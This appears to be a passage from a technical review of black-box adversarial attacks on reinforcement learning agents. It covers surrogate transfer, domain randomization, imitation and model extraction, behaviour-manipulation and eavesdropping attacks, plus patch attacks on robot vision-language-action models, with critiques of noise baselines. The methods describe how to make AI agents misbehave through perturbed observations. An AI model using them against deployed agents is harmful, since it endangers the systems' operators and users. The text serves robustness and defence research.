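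The later results also seem to conflict with the 2022 claim that ordinary and adversarially trained agents share exactly the same sensitive directions. In the 2024 study, the leading directions of adversarially trained agents were in different parts of the screen. Both sets of results can be true if an agent has many sensitive directions and a transferred perturbation only has to match one of them. The Pong results seem to fit this explanation better than they fit a single feature common to several games. Two unaltered runs of the same Pong policy scored only 0.49, yet perturbations from other games nearly always ruined a Pong agent's play.

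### Randomising an unknown simulator

An attacker who knows roughly what robot the victim controls, but not the robot's exact masses or the victim's exact training settings, can train surrogates on many versions of the task. Roboticists use this technique, called domain randomization, to make policies work outside the simulator. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020) applied it to two simulated robots in MuJoCo, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*. The victims received lists of measurements instead of images.

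The researchers varied five things: the masses of the robot's parts (21 settings), the reward function (five), the number of values in the action (five), the training algorithm (four), and the depth of the network (two to four layers). They then trained an attack network f to perturb the observations:

s′ = s + ε · tanh(f(s))

The tanh function keeps every coordinate within the budget ε. Training adjusts f to lower the surrogates' average return, which favours perturbations that don't depend on features specific to one surrogate. In the main tests, the victim was trained in a setting not used to train the attack network.

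Attacks trained with randomised masses, network depth or action size generally matched or beat those trained without randomisation, and sometimes beat white-box attacks. The comparison with white-box attacks somewhat favours the method, because the FGSM and PGD baselines lower the estimated value one frame at a time, while the attack network is trained to lower the return over a whole episode. The variation in action size was also mild, because the simulator discarded surplus values and filled missing ones with zeros.

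Unknown rewards were harder for the attacker to handle, and randomising them sometimes weakened the attack. The Walker2d variants rewarded speeds from 0 to 10, so a perturbation that slows the robot would hurt an agent rewarded for running but might help one rewarded for standing still. Randomising everything at once did not always help. Transfer between algorithms was often strong without any randomisation. In one HalfCheetah test with ε = 0.2, an attack trained on a surrogate that used the SAC algorithm hurt a victim trained with DDPG more than an attack trained on a DDPG surrogate did.

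Pan and colleagues did not include a matched random-noise baseline. Their label "bb-random" refers to the randomised attack. Some budgets were as high as 0.6 per coordinate, so part of the damage may be what any corruption of that size would cause. The comparison between randomised and ordinary transfer still holds because both have the same budget, but the experiment can't show how much of either effect depends on shared weaknesses.

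Newer robot policies often start from the same pretrained model, which is a simpler explanation for why they would share weaknesses across tasks. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. They learn mainly from demonstrations, so most are not reinforcement learning agents. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed one visible patch on a surrogate model and found that it disrupted other models on other tasks. A linear map from the surrogate's visual features explained about 65% of the variation in a target model's features. This is direct evidence that the models' features overlap, which the Atari work lacks.

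Defences for these models also transfer between tasks. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), a defence learned on one set of manipulation tasks raised the task success rate under attack from 22% to 87% on a second set and from 10% to 69% on a third.

### When surrogates fail

Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an attacker cannot rely on transfer even within one game. Their victims were A3C agents, and their surrogates had different network architectures. The table compares their method, advRL-GAN, with FGSM at the larger of the two budgets they tried for each game (0.0005, 0.003 and 0.01). The share of white-box damage is calculated from their scores.

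| Game | No attack | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM | Share of white-box damage | advRL-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 346 | 19 | 117 | 70% | 38 |
| Pong | 20.6 | −21.0 | 19.5 | 3% | −12.1 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 440 | 1,980 | 45% | 1,767 |

Transfer almost completely failed on Pong in one study, but Korkmaz found that directions from other games could defeat a Pong agent. The two studies differ in algorithm, architecture and perturbation budget. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, but success against one Pong agent poorly predicts success against another.

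AdvRL-GAN trains an attacker on the victim's responses, without using a surrogate. One network compresses the clean frame into a short code and adds a learned perturbation to it, and a generator turns the result back into an image. A discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real frames, which pushes the generator to produce natural-looking images. Further penalties keep the altered frame close to the original and steer the victim towards its least preferred action. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's.

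This attack requires much more access than a transfer attack. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but has to run the victim in its own environment for 800,000 training steps, show it altered frames, and observe its rewards and its least preferred action. In return, the changes to the frames are small and concentrated on important objects, such as the paddle and the ball. On Pong, the average change per pixel was about 0.00016, compared with 0.003 for FGSM. Removing the discriminator made the Pong attack stronger but increased the average change to about 0.003.

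Yu and Sun did not test matched random noise either, but the failed transfer on Pong partly makes up for this. The surrogate's FGSM perturbations changed the image about 19 times as much on average as advRL-GAN's did, yet lowered the victim's score by only about one point. So the size of the change alone can't explain why advRL-GAN lowered the score by nearly 33 points.

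## Surrogates trained to imitate the victim

A surrogate that learned the game by itself may play it quite differently from the victim. On Pong, Yu and Sun found that perturbations computed on such a surrogate had almost no effect. An attacker who can record what the victim sees and how it responds can train the surrogate to copy the victim instead. The attack has four steps:

1. Record observations together with the victim's output for each one.
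2. Train a surrogate to give the same outputs for those observations.
3. Compute a white-box perturbation, such as FGSM, on the surrogate for the current observation.
4. Add the perturbation to the victim's observation.

In its simplest form, this attack needs access to the victim but not to the simulator or the rewards. Imitating the victim also removes one cause of failed transfer. FGSM pushes the surrogate away from its own preferred action. If an independently trained surrogate prefers "up" in a frame where the victim prefers "down", the perturbation may only strengthen the victim's preference for "down". A good imitator prefers the same action as the victim in nearly every recorded frame.

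### Copying action values or only actions

Xiao and colleagues fitted their surrogate to the victim's action values. For each recorded frame i, the victim returns a list qᵢ with one value per action, and training minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) · ln( pᵢ(a) / p̂ᵢ(a) ), where pᵢ = softmax(qᵢ / τ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the softmax of the surrogate's values for the frame. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The method follows policy distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's policy.

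The temperature τ controls how much the surrogate learns about the actions the victim rejects. Suppose the victim values three actions at 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5. With τ = 1, the target probabilities are 40%, 36% and 24%. With τ = 0.1, they are 73%, 27% and 0.5%, and with τ = 0.01, the best action gets more than 99.99%. At very low temperatures, the targets therefore contain little more than the victim's choice of action. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the softmax unchanged, so the surrogate learns how the actions compare, which is all FGSM needs, but not how good the situation is.

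An attacker who sees only the chosen actions learns much less from each frame. For example, a linear policy might choose between two actions according to whether w · s is positive. If the attacker sees the value of w · s, each frame gives an equation, w · s = c, and n independent frames determine all n weights. If the attacker sees only the action, each frame gives an inequality, w · s > 0 or w · s < 0, which many different weight vectors satisfy. The attacker learns most from frames in which the victim is close to switching actions, but can't tell which frames those are. Some of the eavesdroppers in Inkawhich and colleagues' work face this problem.

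### Imitation against ordinary transfer

Xiao and colleagues tested the imitation attack on Pong, Enduro, TORCS and two simulated robots. The TORCS victim was a DQN with nine driving actions. They trained one imitator with the victim's architecture and one with a different architecture, along with one surrogate of each architecture that learned to drive independently. The two TORCS architectures differed only in whether two or three fully connected layers followed the convolutional layers, so the test provides little evidence about surrogates with a substantially different design.

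On TORCS, both imitators produced more damaging FGSM perturbations than either independent surrogate. The budgets were 0.05 and 0.10, ten times those used on the Atari games. The 2019 paper plots the results without giving values, and the version that Xiao and colleagues published in 2022 leaves out the imitation attack. It does tabulate the attacks on either side of it, as the total reward over the first 500 frames:

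| Attack on the TORCS victim | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| FGSM from an independent surrogate | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| White-box FGSM | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The independent surrogate did 93% of the white-box damage at the smaller budget and 98% at the larger one. If the 2019 results were similar, imitation could have added at most about seven percentage points before it matched the white-box attack. For the Pong victim in the 2022 paper, there was no gap to close, because white-box FGSM and ordinary transfer both cut its reward from 6 to −14. Imitation probably helps, but these victims were too easy to attack for the experiment to show how much. A victim like Yu and Sun's Pong agent, which ordinary transfer barely affected, would be a better test.

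### Policy imitation as model extraction

Model extraction, a term from computer security, means reproducing a private model from its responses. The copy may be valuable in itself, and the attacker can use its known weights to compute perturbations. Behzadan and Hsu applied model extraction to reinforcement learning agents in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*. Their attacker sees the victim's actions but not its action values, which it estimates using the victim's rewards.

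The surrogate learns by deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a method designed to give an agent a head start from an expert's recorded play. Part of its loss makes the surrogate prefer the recorded action a*:

J = maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + l(a) ] − Q(s, a*)

The margin l(a) is 0.8 for every action except the recorded action a*, where it is zero. This term of the loss is therefore zero only when the value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.8. Other terms fit the values to the rewards that followed over one step and over ten. After this first stage, the surrogate continues training in a replica of the victim's environment, so this attacker needs the recordings, the rewards and the simulator.

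The task was CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Behzadan and Hsu trained copies of three victims on 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 recorded steps, then computed FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.01 on the copies. The table shows how many times per 500-step episode, on average, a perturbation changed the victim's action.

| Victim | 5,000 steps recorded | 2,500 steps | 1,000 steps |
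|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO | 174 | 113 | 75 |

With ten full episodes' worth of recordings, the attack changed about a third of each victim's actions. With only two, the attack on the DQN almost stopped working, while the attack on PPO still changed 15% of its actions. More data helped against every victim, which is good evidence that the quality of the copy matters. But the experiment has no noise baseline, and changing an action does not necessarily lose the episode. In CartPole, the agent can easily correct one wrong push near the balance point on the next step.

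A second experiment measured lost reward but used no perturbations. Behzadan and Hsu trained an attacking agent to decide at which steps to interfere, and assumed that every interference made the victim take the action with the lowest value according to the copy. The victims lost 478 to 491 points on average, with 6 to 11 interferences per episode. Since the maximum score is 500, the pole fell after roughly 9 to 22 steps. This mostly shows how quickly the pole can fall in CartPole. The game has only two actions, so the worst action is the one the victim would not have chosen, and the copied values are useful mainly for deciding when to interfere.

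To make the agent's policy harder to copy, Behzadan and Hsu suggest that it choose at random among actions whose estimated cost stays below a set limit. They did not test this defence, and their pseudocode reverses the inequality, so the agent would choose among actions above the limit instead of below it.

### Accurate predictions, weak perturbations

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker that can only record 500 episodes of observations and actions from a trained victim that has stopped exploring. The attacker has no training environment, can't choose the victim's inputs, and knows nothing about the victim's algorithm or architecture.

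Their surrogate is a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network then common in machine translation. It takes the victim's recent observations and actions, along with the current observation, and predicts either the next action or the next ten. To decide how much history to include, the researchers briefly trained a model for each candidate length up to 50 steps and kept the length whose model predicted best. The table gives the accuracy on held-out recordings of a DQN victim.

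| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

The researchers then computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the model and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 length. On CartPole, the computed perturbations changed the victim's action more often than noise did for DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an improved DQN) agents. But in all three games, they reduced the reward only slightly more than noise did, if at all. Zhao and colleagues concluded that random noise should be the baseline for every attack of this kind.

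That recommendation is sound, and several studies of transfer would be easier to interpret if they had followed it. But the 2019 paper goes too far in suggesting that earlier attacks also barely beat noise. Korkmaz found large differences between computed perturbations and noise. In TORCS experiments published by Xiao and colleagues in 2022, a fixed pattern of random noise left the reward between 582 and 604, slightly above the score without an attack. The agents that Zhao and colleagues attacked may have been unusually sensitive to noise. Their Pong agent failed under a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.8, equivalent to changing each pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by about 0.01. The Space Invaders agent needed a length of at least 4, or about 0.05 per pixel. In the introduction to a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues limit the comparison to attackers with no inside knowledge.

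### Why a good imitator can have poor gradients

Training makes the surrogate's outputs match the victim's on recorded observations, but the attack uses the surrogate's gradient, which describes how the outputs change when an observation moves in directions that ordinary play never produces. Two networks can agree on every recorded observation and still have very different gradients.

The linear Pong policy from earlier shows how large the loss can be. It has 28,224 inputs with weights of size 0.01, and a white-box perturbation with ε = 0.01 shifts its score by 2.8. Suppose that only 2,000 of the inputs ever vary in the recordings and the rest are always zero. An input that is always zero has no effect on the surrogate's output, so training leaves its weight at its random starting value. Even if the surrogate learns the other 2,000 weights perfectly and predicts every recorded action, its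 signs on the remaining 26,224 inputs are random, and their effects mostly cancel. The transferred perturbation then shifts the victim's score by about 0.2, or 7% of the white-box shift. A convolutional network would do better because it applies the same weights all over the screen, but the recordings still don't test its response to small changes in the background.

In this example, the perturbation is still about 12 times as strong as typical noise, so poor gradients alone don't explain why the attacks of Zhao and colleagues did so little better. The design of their surrogate may have made the problem worse. Its inputs include the victim's past actions and earlier frames, but the attacker can perturb only the current frame. In a game where agents often repeat an action for several steps, a model can predict well from the history and rely little on the current frame. Its gradient with respect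 to that frame would then be a poor approximation of the victim's. Comparing the surrogate's accuracy with that of a model that always repeats the last action would help test this explanation.

The attack also pushes the victim into states missing from the recordings used to train the surrogate. A competent Pong agent's paddle rarely drifts far from the ball, so the recordings contain few examples of how the agent recovers. Once a perturbation has caused some mistakes, the surrogate has to predict the victim's behaviour in those situations. Zhao and colleagues observed that their attacks weakened as an episode went on, and suggested this gap in the recordings as the cause. The gap also makes it hard to choose a harmful action to aim for, because the attacker has rarely seen what happens after the victim takes it.

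Neither FGSM nor PGD targeted a harmful action. This fits the CartPole result, where the computed perturbations changed more actions than noise did but were hardly more harmful. An attacker with query access could address the gradient problem by also training the surrogate on the victim's responses to slightly altered frames, which an attacker who only watches cannot collect.

### Delayed misbehaviour

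Because the surrogate predicts ten actions ahead, an attacker can also use it to search for a change to one frame that alters an action several steps later. Zhao and colleagues trained the surrogate on a DQN and tested such perturbations on A2C and Rainbow agents, leaving all later frames clean. With PGD on Space Invaders, the action at the chosen later step differed from the original in 48% to 89% of trials. On Pong, it differed in 50% to 76% of trials for A2C but only 6% to 28% for Rainbow. The paper's highest figure, 93%, is for the immediate action.

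These rates overstate the attacker's control. The test counts any change of action at the chosen step, and one early change may alter the rest of the game. Two unrelated players choosing uniformly at random among six actions would differ at 83% of steps. The table has no noise baseline to separate deliberate timing from such chance differences. The perturbation budget was also 0.3, or 30% of the brightness range, which is easily visible. The experiment shows that altering a single frame can have lasting effects on an agent, but not that an attacker can choose what the agent does later.

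### Imitating the behaviour the attacker wants

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) instead uses imitation to make the victim behave as the attacker chooses, such as slowing a self-driving car at a certain crossing, whatever this does to the victim's reward. The attacker records a few demonstrations of the chosen behaviour, then trains an adversarial policy ν to make the victim's behaviour resemble them. This policy replaces the true observation s with a false one ŝ within the budget.

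No surrogate is necessary, because the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. If the victim's policy is π and the real environment moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), the attacker faces an environment with the transition probabilities

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

The attacker's action in this environment is the false observation. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn ν by trial and error, without computing a gradient through π.

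The reward comes from a discriminator D, a network that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the attacked victim rather than the demonstrations. The attacker receives −ln D at each step, so the reward is about 0.1 when D is 90% and 2.3 when D is 10%. The two networks train in turn, so the discriminator learns to detect the remaining differences while ν learns to remove them. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of measures of the difference between two policies, the ν that earns the most reward also brings the victim as close as possible to the wanted behaviour.

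The researchers define two levels of access. The black-box attacker sees the victim's observations and actions. The "no-box" attacker sees only the observations, so its discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input instead of state-action pairs. They tested the method on simulated robots and a grid world and found that even the no-box version was competitive with attacks that use the victim's weights.

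The name "no-box" is misleading, because the attacker needs extensive access to the victim. It never sees an action, but throughout training it has to feed the victim false observations and watch how the situation changes. This is far more access than Zhao and colleagues had with their 500 recorded episodes. The method avoids their main difficulty because the adversarial policy learns from the victim's real responses to altered observations, including in situations that normal play never reaches. Fan and colleagues also train an attacker from demonstrations, but without running the victim.

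Behaviour-targeted attacks are also hard to defend against, because most defences protect the victim's reward, which these attacks may not reduce. Yamabe and colleagues instead trained agents to react less to small changes in their observations, especially early in an episode. These agents did 28.2% better at their original tasks than agents trained to react less throughout the episode, and were about as robust.

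### Imitating a team of agents

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, extend imitation to teams of cooperating agents. They train one surrogate, or proxy agent, for each member of the team. Each proxy learns from recorded observations and actions, together with a discriminator trained to distinguish its actions from the real agent's. At every step, another learned policy uses the state of the game to choose which agent to attack and which action that agent should take. The Carlini–Wagner method then finds a small change to the agent's observation that makes its proxy choose this action.

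Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting because the attacker never sees the agents' weights, architectures or training algorithm. The attacker still needs to run the team many times to train the selection policy, which learns from the whole state of the game and the negative of the team's reward. Under the threat model, the attacker can also control the agents' actions directly during this training, but has to rely on altered observations afterwards.

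The researchers tested their attack on teams in StarCraft battles, simulated football and a particle navigation game. The attack alters one agent's observation per step, and the table compares it with random noise added to every agent's observation. Lower rewards mean a stronger attack, and the last two columns give the largest change to any observation value.

| Task | No attack | Proxy attack on one agent | Noise on all agents | Size of proxy perturbation | Size of noise |
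|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 20.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 20.0 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 20.0 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 19.2 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Football, counterattack | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Football, 3 vs 1 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Particles, spread | −547 | −1,059 | −1,057 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
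| Particles, reference | −9.7 | −38.8 | −37.7 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The attack reduced the teams' win rates from 100% to zero in the first two StarCraft battles and both football tasks. In the two largest battles, the teams still won 22% and 28% of their games. Noise did similar damage overall, but only with changes two to three times as large, applied to every agent. This is much better evidence for computed perturbations than the results of Zhao and colleagues, but a matched comparison, using noise of the same size on one agent at a time, would show how much the proxies contribute.

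Much of the attack's strength seems to come from choosing the right agent. In all eight tasks, it did more damage than a rival method that directly controls the actions of one fixed agent. No perturbation can give an attacker more control over a single agent than that, so even perfect proxies would not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues chose the Carlini–Wagner method partly because they credit it with a 100% success rate, but that rate applies to the network used to compute the perturbation, which here is the proxy. We can't tell from the rewards how often the real agent took the intended action.

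## Snooping attacks that only eavesdrop on the agent

Several of the imitation attacks run the victim many times or need its rewards and a copy of its environment. Inkawhich and colleagues studied an attacker that learns about the victim only by eavesdropping. It can read and alter frames on their way to the victim, for example when a vehicle sends camera images to a remote server over a wireless network. The attacker records the victim's normal play, trains a proxy model on the recordings, computes perturbations on the proxy and relies on them transferring to the victim. It can't interact with the environment to train a surrogate there, and it doesn't send the victim test inputs.

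### Four levels of eavesdropping

All snooping attackers see the observations. The four threat models differ in whether the attacker also hears the victim's actions and rewards.

| Threat model | What the attacker hears | Proxy | What the proxy predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | observations | psychic | the next frame |
| SR | observations and rewards | assessor | the discounted return from now on |
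| SA | observations and actions | imitator | the victim's action |
| SRA | observations, rewards and actions | any of the three | depends on the proxy |

An attacker with all three signals can also perturb observations only when the victim's possible actions would lead to frames with very different predicted values. This did much more damage than attacking at random moments.

An attacker who can't observe the actions is assumed not to know even how many actions the victim has. In Atari games, however, the frames reveal much of the missing information. The score is on the screen, and the paddle's movement between frames shows which way the victim steered. An S attacker could therefore label each frame with the paddle's next direction of movement and train something close to an imitator. The threat models would differ more for a robot whose camera shows neither its own movements nor its progress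 on the task.

An eavesdropper who can alter frames and observe actions could also query the victim, by treating each altered frame as a query and learning from the victim's response. Inkawhich and colleagues don't use this option, so their SA results may understate what such an attacker could do.

### What each proxy learns

The imitator is a classifier that learns to predict the victim's action from the current observation. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the action the victim took. Inkawhich and colleagues deliberately used an older and smaller DQN architecture for the imitator, so that it differed from the victim's.

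The assessor estimates how well the victim will do from a given state:

V(sₜ) ≈ E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + … ]

After each recorded episode, the attacker works backwards through the rewards to compute this discounted sum for every frame. It then rescales the sums to a standard range and fits the assessor to them with the Huber loss. This loss grows quadratically for small errors but linearly for large ones, so a few extreme returns don't dominate training. The attacker expects the features needed to predict the victim's return to overlap with those the victim uses to earn it.

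The psychic has the least to go on. It minimises the squared error of its predicted frame, so its best prediction is the average of the frames that could come next. Let Fₐ(s) be the average brightness of one pixel in the next frame if the victim takes action a. The psychic's target for that pixel is then

ψ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Fₐ(s)

If the victim moves its paddle left 70% of the time in some situation and right the other 30%, the ideal prediction shows a bright paddle on the left and a fainter one on the right. The predicted picture therefore contains information about the victim's policy, even though the attacker never hears an action. The product rule splits the gradient of the prediction into two parts:

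∇ψ(s) = Σₐ Fₐ(s) · ∇π(a | s) + Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇Fₐ(s)

The sum containing ∇π describes how the victim's choice responds to the input, which is what an attacker wants to know. The sum containing ∇Fₐ describes how the game works, such as how the fish in Seaquest swim. Inkawhich and colleagues acknowledge that these game dynamics make the psychic a noisy source of information about the policy, but they expect some of its features to match the victim's.

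### Similar gradients instead of similar outputs

Researchers had mostly explained transfer between classifiers by similar decision boundaries, meaning that the two networks switch from one class to another at similar inputs. That explanation doesn't fit a psychic, which outputs a picture and has no actions to switch between. Inkawhich and colleagues propose that a proxy only has to use the features of the input in a similar way to the victim. As Inkawhich and colleagues write it, the ideal proxy would minimise

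(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖ ∇J_proxy(xᵢ) − c · ∇J_victim(xᵢ) ‖

over N observations xᵢ, where J_proxy and J_victim are the two networks' losses and c is an unknown constant. The constant is there because only the shape of the gradient matters. FGSM discards its size, and the ℓ2 version of the attack rescales it to length ε. An attacker can't train a proxy on this objective, which contains the victim's own gradient. It serves as a guide for choosing a task whose gradients are likely to have the right shape.

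The sign of c is important, although the paper doesn't discuss it. If c is negative, the proxy is sensitive to the right pixels but gets the direction wrong, so the perturbation has the opposite of its intended effect. The same thing happens in the linear Pong model when sign agreement is below 50%.

How the attack chooses its labels makes this a real concern for two of the proxies. For the imitator, the label is its own preferred action, just as in a white-box attack. For the assessor and the psychic, the label is the proxy's own output plus a small constant κ, because without the constant the loss and its gradient would be zero. With a squared loss, the assessor's gradient at the current frame is

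∇ₓ ( V(x) − V(s) − κ )² = −2κ · ∇V(s) at x = s

If κ is positive, FGSM moves the frame in the direction that lowers the predicted return. But an agent doesn't necessarily choose a worse action when its situation looks worse.

The same calculation for the psychic, with κ added to every pixel, gives a perturbation that makes the predicted frame darker overall. This should remove much of the information about the policy, because the ∇π part of the psychic's gradient nearly cancels when summed over all pixels. Moving a paddle left or right leaves the total brightness of the screen about the same, and the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. If a psychic's perturbations still work, it is probably because they disturb the pixels showing the ball and the paddles, not because the psychic has learned which way the victim will go.

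The evidence for similar gradients is mostly visual. Inkawhich and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show where changing the image most affects a network's output, for a frame of Seaquest. The map of a surrogate trained in the real environment looked very similar to the victim's, and among the proxies, the imitator's map was the closest. The assessor was less sensitive to the victim's submarine than to the objects around it, which could bring future reward, while the psychic was sensitive to anything that moved. In Pong, the psychic's perturbations were noticeably stronger near the ball and paddles but less concentrated there than the others'.

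Saliency maps show where a network is sensitive but not in which direction, so they can't be used to determine whether c is positive. The researchers trained the victims themselves, so they could have tested the hypothesis directly by measuring the cosine similarity between the proxies' gradients and the victims'.

### Removing the effect of noise

The victims were DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Before attacking them, Inkawhich and colleagues tested ordinary agents with small uniform random noise and found that it badly damaged their play. They attribute this to training on Atari frames, which have none of the noise, occlusion and lighting changes found in natural images, so agents never learn to tolerate them. An attack that defeats such an agent may only show that the agent can't cope with an altered screen.

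Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, had made a similar comparison on an A3C agent for Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, while noise of 0.05 or more severely damaged the agent's play. FGSM, tested at 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded at much smaller budgets. The noise only brightened pixels, by half its maximum on average, so part of its effect may come from a brighter screen. Still, this agent was far more sensitive to computed perturbations than to noise, unlike the agents that Zhao and colleagues attacked. Noise tolerance evidently varies between trained agents, so researchers have to measure it on the agents they attack.

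Inkawhich and colleagues trained all their victims with random noise on the screen. These agents withstood noise much better and played almost as well on clean frames. When a proxy's perturbations defeat one of them, sensitivity to that kind of noise is therefore not a good explanation. This is the best noise control among the early black-box studies, though like Korkmaz's, it doesn't rule out that the agents are fragile to unfamiliar structure in the perturbations.

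Hardening also changes the victim, which could help or hinder the attacker. Kos and Song found that an agent retrained on random noise also resisted FGSM better, which suggests that ordinary agents would be easier targets. But an agent that has learned to ignore background noise has to rely more on the ball, the paddles and the enemies. Every proxy should be sensitive to those objects too, so its gradients may match a hardened victim's better than an ordinary one's.

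### How the proxies ranked

To train a proxy, the researchers let the victim play until they had 100,000 labelled observations, then trained on these for 30 passes in batches of 64. They repeated this with fresh sets of observations until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one update on a batch, each set lasts about 47,000 iterations, so training takes about 53 sets, or 5.3 million observations. An Atari agent playing in real time at 15 actions a second would need about four days of continuous play to produce them, and the attacker couldn't speed this up.

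They then perturbed every observation with one-step attacks under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, at five budgets per game, and averaged the victim's total reward over ten episodes. The ℓ2 attack adds

δ = ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

which keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so most of the change goes to the pixels that matter most to the proxy. For comparison, the researchers trained a surrogate in the victim's own environment, as Huang and colleagues had done.

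Imitators were the strongest proxies and did about as much damage as the surrogate in all four games. Assessors generally needed a larger budget to have the same effect. Psychics were generally the weakest, but in Breakout they roughly matched the imitators and the surrogate.

This ranking fits the idea that a proxy works better the more directly it models the victim's policy. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the assessor's weaker results to the difficulty of its task, since rewards in these games are rare and vary a lot, and a proxy that predicts poorly gives less useful gradients. But the labels could also explain these results, because only the imitator's perturbations are computed to make the victim abandon its preferred action. More recordings should help the assessor if the problem is poor prediction, but would help much less if lowering the predicted return is the wrong aim.

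We also can't use the imitator to test whether similar gradients matter more than similar outputs, because a good imitator may share both with the victim. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from the psychic and the assessor, whose attacks work even though their outputs are nothing like the victim's.

### Why the psychic did well in Breakout

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the psychic's success in Breakout to the game's predictable dynamics. The ball bounces off walls, bricks and the paddle in a fixed way, so the current frame and the victim's action determine the next frame. The psychic only has to predict the victim's action, so it can learn the victim's behaviour more precisely. The other games contain objects that the agent doesn't control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

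This explanation is probably roughly right, but predictability may not be the key property. A network can also learn to predict Pong fairly well from four frames, because the opponent mostly follows the ball. Breakout clearly differs in how little moves on the screen. Apart from disappearing bricks, only the ball and the paddle change, and the victim has to track both. Nearly everything that affects the predicted frame therefore also affects the victim's decision. In Seaquest, much of a psychic's gradient falls on fish and divers that may not affect the victim's next move.

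An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by adding an object to Breakout that moves predictably but doesn't affect the game. The psychic's attack should remain strong if predictability explains the result and weaken if clutter does. The comparison covers only four games, so other differences between Breakout and the other three could also be responsible.

### More steps did not help

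The researchers also tried a momentum attack, which takes several small steps and builds up a running direction g:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the earlier direction to keep, and t counts steps of the attack, not of the game. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives each new gradient the same weight. The momentum was meant partly to stop the perturbation from overfitting the network used to compute it, so the attack should have transferred well, but its performance was unimpressive next to the one-step attack.

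Inkawhich and colleagues still suspect that multi-step attacks overfit to the proxy. A one-step attack uses only the proxy's gradient at the real observation. Later steps use its gradients at altered observations, where the attacker has no recordings of the victim and the proxy's behaviour depends on chance details of its own training. Each step therefore fits the attack more closely to the proxy and possibly makes it less effective against the victim. They expect the problem to be greater for proxies trained on a different objective from the victim's, and also to affect surrogates, which learn from different play.

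Zhao and colleagues likewise found PGD no better than FGSM when they attacked through an imitator. This helps an eavesdropper who has to alter each frame before the victim acts, since FGSM takes only one step and is the fastest attack. Neither study measured the proxy's and the victim's losses at each step, which would show overfitting directly as the point where the proxy's loss keeps rising but the victim's doesn't.

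### How strong the comparison is

The surrogate attack that Inkawhich and colleagues call an upper bound is itself a transfer attack, so matching it is little evidence that their imitators came close to a white-box attack. On Yu and Sun's Pong agent, a white-box attack did far more damage than a surrogate. A black-box attacker can also do better than a surrogate by using an imitator that learns from the victim itself, as Xiao and colleagues did in TORCS.

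The researchers also conclude that an attacker can succeed without knowing what the victim is trying to do. This is true in that the psychic isn't given the rules of the game, but it learns from millions of frames of a competent agent pursuing its goal, and each proxy then attacks the same agent that supplied its recordings. The experiment doesn't show how well a proxy works after a few hours of eavesdropping, or against a retrained version of the victim. The amount of recorded data probably matters, as it did for the CartPole copies in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*.

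The attack also perturbs the victim's whole four-frame input and computes a new perturbation at every step, so the same frame can carry a different perturbation each time the victim sees it. An attacker can do this if it alters the input after the frames are stacked, but not if it alters single frames as they arrive from a camera. Zhao and colleagues restricted their attacker to the current frame, which may be one reason their imitators did so much worse.

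### Later tests on other systems

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) applies the SA attack to agents that control the battery of a simulated building. Each observation consists of 31 readings, such as temperature, electricity price and the battery's charge, generated from real data. The attacker trains an imitator on past observations and actions without knowing the victim's architecture, then uses a one-step attack.

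Random noise needed almost ten times the budget to change the victim's action as often as the snooping attack did, and the noise had no significant effect on electricity use at any budget up to 0.2. The snooping attack's advantage over noise is clearer here than in Zhao and colleagues' results, and the victims here had not been hardened against noise.

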